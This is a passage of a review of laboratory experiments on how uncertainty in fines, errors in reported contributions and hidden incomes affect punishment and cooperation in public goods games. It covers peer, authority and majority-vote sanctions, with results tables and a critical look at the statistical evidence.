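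They had expected risk-averse people to punish less when the outcome was uncertain, assuming that people who dislike risk for themselves also dislike it when it affects someone else's money. To test this, they had everyone choose ten times between a safer and a riskier lottery. Risk aversion predicted neither cooperation nor punishment, but with only nine punishers, they could have detected only a very strong link between risk aversion and punishment. They suggest, among other explanations, that someone who wants to hurt a partner may not care about the risk that partner faces.

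### Uncertain penalties without a group

In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) found that chance made people more obedient in an experiment without groups. They gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 27 choices. In each, a student could keep 40 shekels, about 8 dollars, or take another 30 and risk being caught and fined. The computer paid out two of the choices at random, and the students learned the outcomes only at the end.

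Baker and colleagues varied what the students knew about the penalty while holding its average constant. One choice carried a 30 percent chance of a 50-shekel fine. In one variant, a coin toss set the fine at 40 or 60 shekels. In another, the fine stayed at 50 and a coin toss set the chance of being caught at 20 or 40 percent. In the least certain variants, the students knew the two possible values but not how likely each was. The table shows how often the students took the extra money.

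| Chance of being caught | Fixed fine | Fine set by coin toss | Two possible fines, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 57% | 40% | 37% |
| Set by coin toss | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Two possible values, odds unknown | 39% | 33% | 23% |

A fine that varied by only 10 shekels either way reduced rule-breaking by almost a third. One of the three researchers had predicted the opposite from prospect theory, as Salahshour and colleagues later did. Baker and colleagues suggest that their students weighed the fine against the extra 30 shekels instead of judging it by itself, so the whole choice looked like a risky gain, which people tend to avoid.

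That can't explain the effect of uncertain detection, because a coin toss between a 20 and a 40 percent chance of being caught is still a 30 percent chance, with the same fine. The students avoided it anyway. They may have disliked options that were hard to evaluate, since they could always keep their 40 shekels without working anything out. If so, the experiment shows that people avoid complicated gambles, and they might have done the same if none of the 27 choices had involved a fine. The result could still matter for law enforcement, because a potential offender can also choose to do nothing.

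Unlike free riding, taking the money in these choices harmed nobody. It also paid on average in all 27 choices, by between 7.5 and 24 shekels, whereas Dov loses money on average if Ana reliably fines him 6. No student had to decide whether to punish. Qin and Wang's computer-imposed fines also worked best at a 50 percent chance. People in these two experiments could not respond to uncertainty by punishing more, but that response caused most of the losses in the 2022 experiment.

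### Harm that chance can hide

Random error can also protect the person who causes the harm. Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, introduced a game in which two players each receive money and simultaneously decide how much of the other's money to destroy. Destroying it earns them nothing. Pairs played repeatedly, and in one condition the computer also destroyed money at random, so a player who lost some could not tell whether the other was responsible. In that condition, players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of their decisions. When both could see who had destroyed what, destruction soon became rare.

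Destroying another player's money here is not punishment, because neither player had done anything wrong. Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) quotes Abbink and Sadrieh as attributing the difference between the conditions to fear of retaliation, not to kindness. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) shows that fear of retaliation is not the only reason. In its experiment, people played only once, so nobody could retaliate, and they had to pay to destroy the other player's money. Significantly more people did so when there was a chance that the money would be lost anyway. Abbink and Herrmann suggest that people feel less guilty about harm that might have happened without them.

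Both findings might help explain why antisocial punishment rose with random multipliers, but a random multiplier gives much less cover. Dov loses money only if someone chose to fine him, so Ana can hide at most how much she spent. Sousa's design gives her no cover, since a failed fine takes nothing and a successful one takes exactly what she intended. That might be why high contributors received so few points at 20 percent enforcement, even though a point cost the punisher only 0.2 units on average. But nobody has compared the two kinds of noise directly, and the points may also have been few because groups that give little have few high contributors to punish.

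### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Do the same people meet again? | Did certain fines raise cooperation? | Cooperation when chance was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salahshour and colleagues | Yes, 20 rounds | Not measured | Lower, with the same average fine |
| Sousa, 80% enforcement | Yes, 10 rounds | Not measured | Little changed, with a fifth off the average fine |
| Sousa, 20% enforcement | Yes, 10 rounds | Not measured | About half, with four fifths off the average fine |
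| Walker and Halloran | No | No | Little changed, with the same average fine |
| Duersch and Servátka | No | No | Little changed, with the same average fine |

The one-shot results don't show whether noise would damage a fine that works, so we can't conclude that noise does harm only when people play repeatedly. Noise can weaken a fine's effect only if the fine has one, and the certain fine had no detectable effect in either experiment that people played once (third column). In Salahshour and colleagues' experiment, punishers took 3 units for each unit they spent, compared with 1 or 2 in the other two experiments. Halloran's second experiment suggests that a heavier fine can work in a single round, but it had no uncertain condition.

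Duersch and Servátka's players could only cooperate or defect, which can hide small changes in behavior. They couldn't give about half, as many of Salahshour and colleagues' players did under random fines. But Walker and Halloran's players could give any number of tokens from 0 to 10, and their contributions didn't fall either. The all-or-nothing choice is therefore not needed to explain the missing effect, though it may have contributed to it in Duersch and Servátka's experiment.

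Sample size matters most for Sousa's comparison between 80 and 100 percent. The standard error reported by Salahshour and colleagues implies that average contributions had a standard deviation of about 1.8 units out of 10 across their groups. If Sousa's groups varied proportionally as much, comparing eight groups with eight others would detect a fall as large as the one under high noise only about one time in four. The similar contributions at 80 and 100 percent are thus weak evidence that noise was harmless. Sample size matters less in Mannheim, where the 95 percent interval for the effect of the coin toss on cooperation runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 27.

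Repetition, learning and retaliation are much harder to separate, because people can learn from fines or retaliate only if the game continues. The first round of a repeated game gives some idea of the effect of uncertainty before either can happen. In Sousa's first round, players gave 11.03 units under certain enforcement, 7.78 at 80 percent and 9.03 at 20 percent. Uncertainty seems to have made people cautious from the start, though some of this must be chance, since players at 20 percent gave more than those at 80 percent. Repetition then closed the gap between the groups at 80 percent and those whose fines were certain.

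When fines had a 20 percent chance of going through, players may have learned that they seldom did, or may have lowered their contributions because others did, as people do when there are no fines. Sousa found that people gave more in groups where more fines had gone through in earlier rounds. This estimate also picks up any general rise in contributions over time, because the count goes up by one each round when enforcement is certain. Without that problem it could have been good evidence for learning, since luck decided the count within each condition. Sousa acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of seeing it carried out. *Risk and Retribution* gives better evidence that experience matters, because its participants moved away from random fines only after playing under them, although the experience that mattered could have been losing money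 or facing other players' revenge.

The evidence that retaliation is the main cause is weaker. In the 2022 data, people punished only slightly more after others had punished them, and Abbink and Herrmann found that chance can encourage people to harm each other even when nobody can retaliate. But neither result shows what happens after an unusually heavy fine, when retaliation seems most likely.

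The kind of noise may matter as much as repetition. At 80 percent enforcement in Sousa's experiment, the loss per unit spent had a standard deviation of 1.2, slightly more than the 1.15 in the medium-noise condition of Salahshour and colleagues' 2022 experiment. The total loss also varied more in Sousa's experiment, because one draw decided all the fines in a group. Yet contributions hardly changed there, while the share of high contributors in the 2022 experiment was about a third lower with medium noise than with exact fines. When fines were enforced in Sousa's experiment, they were never heavier than the punishers intended, and the target learned exactly how many points the group had assigned. With the random multiplier in the 2022 experiment, a fine could be much too heavy, and nobody could tell how strongly the group disapproved. Either difference could explain the results, but so could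 the small number of groups.

An experiment with a random multiplier and a strong average fine could separate these explanations by keeping some groups together, regrouping others after every round as in Fehr and Gächter's design, and having others play only once. If contributions fell in the one-shot groups, the fall would not require learning or retaliation. If they fell among the regrouped players only after several rounds, those players would have to be learning from fines in general, since they could not retaliate against the group that had fined them. A fall only in the fixed groups would suggest retaliation or a loss of trust between particular people.

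## Experiments in which people see each other's contributions with error

Sousa's punishers always knew what the others had given, and chance played a role only after they had chosen their fines. If the reports of contributions are unreliable, Ana has to decide whether to believe what she sees on her screen before she decides what to do about Dov.

### Fining on private, unreliable reports

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), had 192 students at the University of Bonn play ten rounds in 48 fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 units a round, and each unit contributed to a shared pot returned 0.4 units to every member of the group. After contributing, each player saw a number for each of the other three. With a fixed probability this was the true contribution, and otherwise the computer replaced it with one of the other 20 whole numbers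 from 0 to 20, all equally likely. The computer drew separately for each observer, so if Dov gave 20, Ana's screen might show 20, Ben's 3 and Cleo's 14. Players knew the probability but never learned which numbers were wrong.

Players then had a separate 10 units for fining, and each unit they spent took 3 from the player they fined. The reports were right all the time, 90 percent of the time or half the time. In a fourth condition, the reports were right half the time and nobody could fine. Twelve groups played under each condition. The table's figures for exact reports without fines come from data that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had collected in the same laboratory.

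| Reports correct | Fines possible | Contribution | How often a player fined a given other | Units spent per fine | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 2.20 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 2.07 | about 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 1.84 | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | – | 35.3 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | – | about 35.5 |

Earnings include the 10 units for fining, so each player would earn 30 if nobody gave or fined, and 42 if everybody gave everything and nobody fined. The two approximate figures are calculated from the contributions and fines.

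In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, players fined about twice as often when half the reports were wrong as when all were right (p = 0.024). Each fine was slightly smaller (p = 0.053), but total spending on fines still rose by almost two thirds. The researchers had expected people to hold back when they might be fining an innocent person, in line with the legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person.

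Much of the increase in punishment came from people responding to the low contributions they saw on their screens. If Dov gives all 20 units and half the reports are wrong, each of the others has a 37.5 percent chance of seeing a number below 15, and there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of them does. Once the regression controls for how far each reported contribution fell short of the punisher's own, the remaining difference between the conditions is small and not significant.

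A more flexible regression shows that players allowed for the errors. With exact reports, each unit of apparent shortfall raised the inclination to fine by 0.47 points, compared with 0.34 when 90 percent of reports were right and 0.16 when half were. But when half the reports were wrong, players were also much readier to fine someone whose reported contribution was about the same as their own. So apparent free riders were fined less, while people who appeared to have given enough were fined more.

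Both changes weaken deterrence, and the errors weaken it further. With only two possible reports, an error rate of ε shrinks the deterrent to 1 − 2ε of its full size. With 21 possible reports, the difference between the expected fines for two contributions g and h is

(1 − ε − ε/20) × (fine for a report of g − fine for a report of h)

because an error is almost as likely to produce any given number whatever Dov gave. The bracket is 0.895 when ε is 0.1 and 0.475 when ε is 0.5. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo each give 15 units and Dov gives nothing, which saves him 9 units compared with giving 15. Combining this formula with the regression, the extra fines would cost him about 27 units with exact reports, 12 or 13 with 90 percent accuracy, and 3 or 4 with 50 percent. The estimates are rough, but they match the contributions, which held up at 90 percent accuracy and dropped by a third at 50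 percent.

When half the reports were wrong, groups that could fine contributed somewhat more than groups that could not (11.3 against 8.8, p = 0.133) but earned clearly less (31.2 against 35.3, p = 0.007). Without fines, wrong reports barely changed contributions. So the errors lowered earnings through the fines, and any group could have avoided this loss by not fining.

The effect of a 10 percent error rate is less clear. The table below shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the groups realized, where 30 units is 0 percent and 42 is 100 percent.

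| Reports correct | Fines possible | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | No | 54% | 34% |
| 100% | No | 55% | 37% |

When reports were exact, early fines led to higher earnings later. When reports were 90 percent accurate they didn't, and Grechenig and colleagues conclude that even very little noise has profound implications for earnings. That seems too strong. The gap between 69 and 44 percent is not significant at the usual level (p = 0.072), and over all ten rounds the groups with 90 percent accuracy earned about as much as groups that couldn't fine. The experiment shows that a small amount of error can cancel the benefit of fines, but not that it makes them harmful.

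Players who had given less than the others' average raised their contribution by about 0.7 units for each punishment point they received. Players who had given at least the average cut theirs by about 0.5. Neither response changed detectably with the accuracy of the reports. The cut was only about 0.2 units per point when half the reports were wrong, but the difference is no larger than its standard error and could easily be chance. It is therefore weak evidence that players discount punishment that might be a mistake. The regression also can't distinguish punishment based on a false report from punishment imposed out of spite.

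Grechenig and colleagues take their results to support high standards of proof in law, and in some settings no sanctions at all. Their argument is good when reports are right half the time, but few courts would convict on evidence that poor. Unlike judges, their punishers also paid for the fines they imposed and acted without consulting each other.

### Fifty rounds with false records

Fines can take more than ten rounds to pay off, so Ambrus and Greiner had their groups play fifty. The 339 students, from the University of New South Wales, played in fixed groups of three. The payoffs were the same as in the long games of Gächter, Renner and Sefton, except that each player had to either keep all 20 units or contribute them all. A player earned 10 units more by keeping the money than by contributing it.

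In half the groups, whenever a player contributed, there was a 10 percent chance that everyone's screen would show no contribution. Players who gave nothing were always shown as giving nothing. The experimenters told players their actual earnings only at the end, so that players couldn't use them to detect errors in the record.

Groups also had either no fines, standard fines or strong fines. Under the standard fines, each punishment point cost 1 unit and took 3 from its target, but a target could not lose more than they had made that round from the pot and any money they kept. Under the strong fines, each point took 6, even if the total exceeded the target's earnings for the round. A player could assign up to five points to each of the other two group members.

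| Records | Fines | Contribution | Points assigned per player | Net profit | Change from no fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 5.59 | – | 22.80 | – |
| Exact | Standard | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 | +0.86 |
| Exact | Strong | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 | +2.65 |
| 10% error | None | 4.04 | – | 22.02 | – |
| 10% error | Standard | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 | −2.92 |
| 10% error | Strong | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 | +1.46 |

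Standard fines raised net profit by 0.86 units a round when the records were exact and lowered it by 2.92 when they contained errors. Strong fines still left players slightly ahead when there were errors, but the difference could be due to chance.

Each extra unit of average contribution adds half a unit to average earnings, and each punishment point destroys 4 units under standard fines and 7 under strong ones. When the records contained errors, standard fines raised contributions by 5.56 units, which added 2.8 units a round to average earnings, but punishment destroyed about 5.8. Strong fines raised contributions by 12 units, which added 6, and punishment destroyed about 4.6. Each point destroyed more under strong fines, but players used fewer than half as many points.

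Ambrus and Greiner report that when people see contributions with error, earnings are lower with standard fines than with none, and rise again with strong ones. Standard fines were severe enough to cost a lot of money but too weak to make everyone contribute, so people kept fining throughout the game. When the records are exact, earnings rise with each step in severity.

The data support the U shape more firmly in some comparisons than in others. The table gives p-values for differences in net profit, all but one from tests that rank the groups by earnings and treat each group as one observation.

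| Comparison | Exact records | 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fines against none | 0.737 | 0.319 |
| Strong fines against none | 0.035 | 0.133 (regression) |
| Strong fines against standard | 0.352 | 0.033 |

In the ranking test, the rise in earnings from standard to strong fines is significant, but the fall from no fines to standard fines isn't. A regression that compares average earnings does find that fall significant at the 5 percent level. The two methods can disagree if a few groups lost a great deal while the others did about as well as groups without fines, since a ranking ignores the size of the losses. The abstract's statement that standard fines significantly lower earnings is therefore true of the regression but not of the ranking test. Ambrus and Greiner have better evidence that errors in the records lowered earnings under standard fines (p = 0.024). The same comparison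 gives p = 0.069 for strong fines and p = 0.511 for groups without fines.

The strong fines also had a different multiplier from the standard fines and lacked their limit. That limit probably mattered little for free riding, because two people could take at most 30 units from a player under standard fines, and someone who keeps everything while the others give earns 40.

Standard fines would probably not have done better in a longer game. Earnings in most conditions, including the one with standard fines, were no higher in rounds 31 to 50 than in rounds 11 to 30, and the ranking tests give similar results for the last 20 rounds alone.

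### Where the extra fines went

The obvious explanation for the loss is that people fined innocent contributors, who then stopped giving. Ambrus and Greiner's figures allow a check. They report how many points players received on average when the record showed a contribution and when it didn't. Since punishers could not tell a false record from a true one, a contributor with a false record should have received about as many points as a real free rider. On that assumption, the points assigned per player and round under standard fines divide like this:

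| Points that fell on | Exact records | 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had given nothing | 0.51 | 1.16 |
| Contributors with a correct record | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Contributors with a false record | – | 0.11 |
| Total | 0.64 | 1.45 |

Only about 7 percent of the punishment went to people whose records were wrong, which accounts for roughly an eighth of the increase in punishment. Most of the extra punishment went to real free riders. There were more of them, and each received more points on average (2.24 compared with 1.34), although the difference in points is not significant.

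Being fined also discouraged contributors with false records less than those with correct ones. Each punishment point made a contributor with a correct record about 10 percentage points less likely to give in the next round. For those with false records, adding up the relevant regression terms gives a drop of only about 2 percentage points. Because the record was public, these players could see why others had fined them, and they seem to have made allowances for the error, which contributors with correct records had no reason to do.

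Ambrus and Greiner suggest a second reason for the loss: fines were less effective at getting free riders to contribute when records could be wrong. Their estimate is in that direction, at about one percentage point less per punishment point, but its standard error is larger than the effect.

With exact records and standard fines, most groups ended up with either everyone or nobody contributing. More groups stayed in between when the records contained errors. Fewer groups then reached full contribution in the last ten rounds (p = 0.048), and none both started and finished at full contribution.

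Even when all three members of a group contribute, there is a 27 percent chance in each round that the screen shows at least one of them as a free rider, and this is almost certain to happen at least once in ten rounds. Many people give only if others do, so a single false record can start a decline in contributions even if no one is fined. Strong fines may have worked because they kept people giving despite these errors. A player whose record showed no contribution lost 10 units on average under strong fines, as much as they would gain by keeping the money, compared with 6.7 units under standard fines.

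Even then, if all three players give in every round and the others respond to each bad record as they did on average under strong fines, false records reduce each player's earnings by about 1.2 units a round, out of the 10 they gain from cooperation.

### Agreeing on who deserves a fine

Grechenig and colleagues made errors private, so each observer could see something different, while Ambrus and Greiner made them public, so everyone saw the same mistake. Suppose that Dov contributes everything and reports are right 90 percent of the time. With a public record, the whole group mistakes him for a free rider in one round out of ten and may fine him together. With private reports, the three others all see the truth 73 percent of the time, exactly one sees a false number 24 percent of the time, and two or three do in the remaining 3 percent. The average number of misinformed people is the same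 either way, but private errors give Dov smaller and more frequent undeserved fines than public errors do.

A public record, even a wrong one, also lets the group agree on whom to fine. With private reports, Ana's report may show Dov as a free rider while Ben's shows him as a contributor, so only Ana fines him. If Dov did free ride, he faces only part of the fine that an informed group would have imposed. If he contributed, he can't tell whether Ana was misinformed or spiteful. A contributor with a false public record can tell that the others were misinformed, which may be why such contributors stayed fairly cooperative in Sydney.

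Private reports contain more information if people can pool them. When each of three reports is right 90 percent of the time, at least two are right 97 percent of the time. The players in Bonn could not pool their reports. Voting on fines is one way to do it, and Ambrus and Greiner later studied groups that vote.

The errors in Sydney were also one-sided, while those in Bonn went in both directions. With one-sided errors, free riders are never recorded as contributing, so the group can trust any record that shows a contribution. Only bad records are doubtful, and they become more doubtful as people contribute more often. If people contribute 48 percent of the time, as they did under standard fines, about one bad record in twelve is false. At 80 percent it is two in seven, and at 95 percent two in three. A group in which nearly everyone contributes should therefore stop fining people for a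 single bad record. But the screen listed the other players in a new random order each round, so nobody could wait to see whether the same person got a second one.

When errors can make contributions look either higher or lower than they were, neither a good report nor a bad one proves what a player gave. In the Bonn experiment, when half the reports were wrong, a player who gave nothing had a more than one in four chance of appearing to any given observer to have given at least 10 of 20 units. An observer therefore risks making a mistake whether she fines a player or not.

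The experiments don't support the prediction, which follows from this reasoning, that private two-sided errors do more harm. An error rate of 10 percent reduces the difference between the expected fines for giving and not giving by about a tenth in both designs. In Bonn it cost players about 1.2 units out of a possible gain of 12. In Sydney, under standard fines, it cost 4.6 out of 10. One possible reason is that Sydney's players could only give everything or nothing, so every error made someone appear to have given nothing, while a false report in Bonn could still show a contribution of 14 or 18. The Sydney game also used smaller groups and was five times as long, so comparing the two experiments can't show which kind of error is worse. That would require varying the kind of error within one experiment.

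### Contributions without the means to judge them

Even when people see contributions accurately, they may not be able to judge them without knowing how much each person had to give. A contribution of 2 units from Dov is everything he had if he started with 2, but only a fifth if he started with 10. People can exploit this by hiding how much they had. Bornstein and Weisel (2010), in *Punishment, Cooperation, and Cheater Detection in "Noisy" Social Exchange*, mention that the Anbara, an Aboriginal people with strictly enforced rules about sharing food, often eat much of what they gather before they get back to camp.

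In their experiment, the amount of money each player received varied by chance and averaged 5 units a round. In one condition everyone saw what the others had received, and in the other each player saw only their own amount. Eighteen groups played in each condition, with and without fines. When the amounts were public, fines raised cooperation to about the level found in other experiments. When they were private, players spent about 60 percent as much on fines as when they were public, and the fines had almost no effect on cooperation. The most and least cooperative members differed clearly in how often they fined others and were fined when amounts were public, but those differences disappeared or reversed when amounts were private.

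Bornstein and Weisel considered whether the fines were too harsh, since a fine of 3 units hurts more when people have 5 than when they have 20. They think this is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same fines worked well when those amounts were public.

In *Punishment Cannot Sustain Cooperation in a Public Good Game with Free-Rider Anonymity* (2010), Patel, Cartwright and Van Vugt studied people who may have a good reason for not contributing that others cannot see. Free riders could therefore be mistaken for people with such a reason. Although the experiment gave free riders only weak anonymity, people punished less, and punishment could not sustain cooperation.

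Hiding people's means reduced punishment in both experiments, while wrong reports of contributions increased it in Bonn and Sydney. This may be partly because wrong reports make contributors look like free riders, which gives people more apparent offences to punish. When means are hidden, people instead have a reason to excuse low contributions, which protects free riders as well as the poor.

De Geest and Kingsley point out in *Norm Enforcement with Incomplete Information* that people can also plan around a hidden income. A rich player can give what a poor one would and be sure that others see exactly that amount, whereas a free rider can't rely on a random error to make a low contribution look decent. In their experiment, two members of each group of four always received 30 units and two received 10, and everyone knew this. When players could also see who had which amount, groups punished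 anyone who gave less than they had. When they couldn't, groups mostly didn't punish a contribution of 10, and they punished a contribution of zero about as hard as if it came from a rich player. Cooperation was lower than with full information, but it didn't collapse.

The players in that experiment judged each other by the amount contributed, which they could see. This standard let rich players give only a third of their money without being punished, but it also protected poor players who gave everything. Bornstein and Weisel's players would have found it harder to settle on an amount, because their incomes changed every round and nobody was reliably rich or poor.

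### Chance in the outcome while everyone's choice is visible

Chance can also hide what people did if others judge them by results. In *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero found that random variation in payoffs lowered cooperation between two players who met repeatedly. Players misjudged each other's choices, which made it harder to withhold cooperation only in response to defection.

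Xiao and Kunreuther (2012), in *Punishment and Cooperation in Stochastic Social Dilemmas*, showed each player what the other had done, to test whether chance in the outcome still affects punishment. They had 310 students at the University of Pennsylvania play in pairs for ten rounds. Each player had 48 units and could pay 12 to help prevent an accident that would cost each of them 24. The accident could not happen if both paid. It happened 40 percent of the time if one paid and 64 percent if neither did. In a second version, players lost the expected amounts with certainty, rounded to whole units. Each lost 12 if both paid and 15 if neither did. If only one paid, that player lost 22, including the 12 paid, and the other lost 10.

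Some pairs could not fine each other. In others, either player could pay 1 unit to take 3 from the other, up to a total of 24. In a third set, players could fine their partner only if they had invested and their partner had not.

| Who could fine | Players who invested, certain losses | Players who invested, chance losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% | 37% |
| Either player | 52% | 48% |
| Only investors, and only non-investors | 85% | 65% |

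Without fines, investment was about the same whether losses were certain or depended on chance. When only investors could fine, chance losses lowered investment by 19 percentage points (p = 0.01). Investors became less willing to fine partners who had not invested, doing so in 86 percent of cases when losses were certain and 56 percent when they depended on chance. These rates come from few cases, about 37 with certain losses and 71 with chance losses, because most pairs in these conditions cooperated.

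Investors could not be fined in this experiment, but randomness still reduced cooperation. Randomness can therefore reduce cooperation without the antisocial punishment that Salahshour and colleagues blame. However, only the losses from the game were random, and the fines were exact, so the result doesn't rule out their explanation of how random fines reduce cooperation.

Xiao and Kunreuther suggest that investors left more non-investors unpunished because people are less sure what counts as wrong when a gamble may turn out well. If neither player invests and no accident happens, both keep all their money, which is the best possible result for the pair, so someone who doesn't invest might be selfish or might sincerely think the risk worth taking. Investors fined 62 percent of non-investors after an accident and 53 percent when none had happened, but a regression finds no effect of the accident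 on fines. Liddell and Kruschke's students, by contrast, did fine people for bad luck. Xiao and Kunreuther did not ask players what they thought others ought to do, so their explanation remains a guess.

Unrestricted fines worked poorly in both versions, largely because of feuds. With chance losses, players who had not invested were fined 70 percent of the time if they had fined their partner in the round before, and 8 percent of the time if they hadn't. The evidence of retaliation is far stronger than in the 2022 experiment with random multipliers, perhaps because players in a pair know who fined them. But some of the pattern must come from pairs in which both players were already hostile.

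None of the fines raised earnings. Players earned about 33 units a round without fines and with the restricted ones, and about 31 when both players could fine. A pair that always invested lost only 3 units less per person than a pair that never did, so even rare fines could cancel the gain from cooperating. The money at stake was also small, because the experimenters paid only one randomly chosen pair, for one round. A pair's chance of being paid depended on the size of its session, but Xiao and Kunreuther compared sessions of different sizes and saw no sign that this chance affected how much people cooperated.

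## Experiments with central, collective and elected sanctions under error

In most of the experiments described so far, any player could fine any other on their own. Contributors lost money when a punisher misread what they gave or wanted to hurt them. An authority or a majority vote might stop the spiteful fines, but it relies on the same reports as individual punishers and can make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving the power to punish to one person, to a majority of the group and to a computer.

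### One punisher instead of several

Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, had 240 students in Bonn play 30 rounds in fixed groups of five. Four members could each put up to 20 units into a pot that returned 0.4 units to every member for each unit contributed. The fifth, called the authority, contributed nothing but received the same return. In half the groups only the authority could fine the others, and in the rest the four contributors could fine each other while the authority only observed. Everyone saw the same report of each contribution, which was accurate 100, 75 or 50 percent of the time. A wrong report showed one of the other possible amounts at random.

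A punishment point took 3 units from its target, and the rules spread the remaining costs so that the total loss per point was 5 units under both arrangements. Each unit contributed added 1 to the group's total, so a point recovered its cost only if it led to at least five more units of contributions.

The two arrangements did not differ detectably in contributions, punishment or earnings when reports were exact or when half of them were wrong. When 75 percent were right, groups with peer punishment fined more in the first fifteen rounds (p = 0.027) and contributed more in the last fifteen (p = 0.046). Fischer and colleagues at one point call early earnings under peer punishment significantly lower, but their test gives p = 0.142. The two significant differences may be due to chance, because they made 18 such comparisons and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. About two would meet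 that threshold if the arrangements were equivalent. With eight groups per condition, they could also have missed a moderate difference.

Wrong reports lowered contributions under both an authority and peer punishment. In the last fifteen rounds, the difference in contributions between exact reports and reports that were wrong half the time had a p-value of 0.002 under an authority and 0.012 under peers. An authority's reports are no more accurate than those peers receive, so the reasoning from the earlier Bonn experiment applies to both. Compared with exact reports, random reports shrink the gap between the expected fines for two contributions to 72.5 percent of its size at 75 percent accuracy, and to 45 percent when half the reports are wrong.

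The single authority did largely stop the fines on generous players. With exact reports, and for a given contribution, the regression implies that players below the group's average lost about twice as much to fines as players above it when peers punished, and nearly ten times as much when the authority did. Fischer and colleagues suggest that contributors fine generous players partly because generosity makes their own behavior look worse, or because they are settling scores. The authority has neither reason, since it cannot contribute and nobody can fine it.

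The table shows how much players changed their contribution from one round to the next, depending on whether they had given less or more than the group's average and whether someone had fined them.

| Reports correct | Who fines | Below average, not fined | Below average, fined | Above average, not fined | Above average, fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Peers | +1.1 | +3.7 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
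| 100% | Authority | +2.6 | +5.0 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| 75% | Peers | +1.2 | +3.3 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| 75% | Authority | +2.7 | +5.0 | −3.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | Peers | +2.0 | +3.1 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| 50% | Authority | +2.6 | +2.6 | −3.9 | −3.9 |

Low givers raised their contributions even when nobody fined them, which Fehr and Gächter's figures could not show. With exact reports, a fine added roughly 2.5 units to that rise, whether it came from peers or the authority. When half the reports were wrong, the authority's fines added nothing. Players never learned what the reports about them said, so a fined player could not tell whether the fine was for the real contribution or for a random number.

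Among fined players, larger fines were mostly associated with smaller increases in giving. This is hard to explain if fines work only by costing players money, but the heaviest fines may have gone to the most stubborn players or occurred in the most hostile groups.

So the authority targeted fines more accurately, but this had little effect on overall giving. Generous players cut back in most cases anyway, probably because others gave less than they did, and fines from peers did not make them cut back significantly more. Replacing peer fines with a single authority therefore saves the money those fines destroy but does not restore contributions. It also leaves enforcement to one person, who may be unwilling to pay for it. Earlier comparisons with exact reports, which Fischer and colleagues review, had mixed results. In two of them, contributions were higher when everyone could punish. In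 a third, they were about the same, but peers spent more on punishment.

### Fines that need a majority

*Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) compared three ways of deciding on fines. In Sydney, 480 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player either kept 50 points or gave them all to a pot that returned 15 points to every member for each contribution, so a player earned 35 more by keeping the points. In half the groups, the public record showed 10 percent of contributions as free riding, as in Ambrus and Greiner's earlier fifty-round experiment.

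When players fined individually, each could pay 5 points to take 15 from another. Under voting, a player lost 60 points if at least three of the other four voted for the fine, and all four then paid 5 points each, however they had voted. In the third system, which Ambrus and Greiner call dictator punishment, the computer picked one of the other four at random for each possible target, and that person's decision counted for all four. A fine that everyone supported therefore cost the group the same in all three systems.

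| Records | Who decides | Contribution (of 50) | Taken by fines | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Each player | 23.33 | 5.96 | 53.72 |
| Exact | Majority vote | 36.75 | 2.40 | 65.18 |
| Exact | One random member | 27.57 | 10.63 | 49.61 |
| 10% error | Each player | 18.78 | 6.36 | 50.92 |
| 10% error | Majority vote | 27.58 | 4.37 | 57.97 |
| 10% error | One random member | 21.03 | 10.94 | 45.93 |

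Voting groups earned the most both with exact records and with errors, and in both cases they earned significantly more than groups in which players fined individually (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003). With errors, the difference was 7 points per round. About 4.4 of those points came from higher contributions and 2.7 from spending less on fines and losing less to them.

A vote filters out fines that few people want. Suppose each of Dov's four co-players would fine him without good reason 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If they fine individually, he loses 6 points on average. If a fine needs three votes, he is fined less than half a percent of the time and loses about 0.2 points on average. Now suppose he has free ridden and each would fine him 70 percent of the time. He loses 42 points on average when they fine individually and 39 under a vote, so voting barely reduces the justified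 punishment. But if each would fine him for free riding only 40 percent of the time, voting cuts his average loss from 24 points to 11.

The Sydney groups look like a favorable case for voting. Players recorded as non-contributors lost about 9 points a round under both voting and individual fining, while players recorded as contributors lost 2.1 points to individual fines and almost nothing under voting. A contributor fined 15 points by an individual was about 15 percentage points less likely to contribute in the next round, but there was no detectable drop under voting.

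Voting can't filter out an error in a public record, because every voter sees the same record. Real contributors therefore still lost 2.0 points a round under voting when the records contained errors, compared with 3.4 under individual fining, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.239). Errors reduced voting groups' net profit by 7.2 points a round, nearly half of what they had gained above the 50 points each player started with. Under individual fining, errors reduced net profit by only 2.8 points, which could also be chance, but those groups had little gain to lose.

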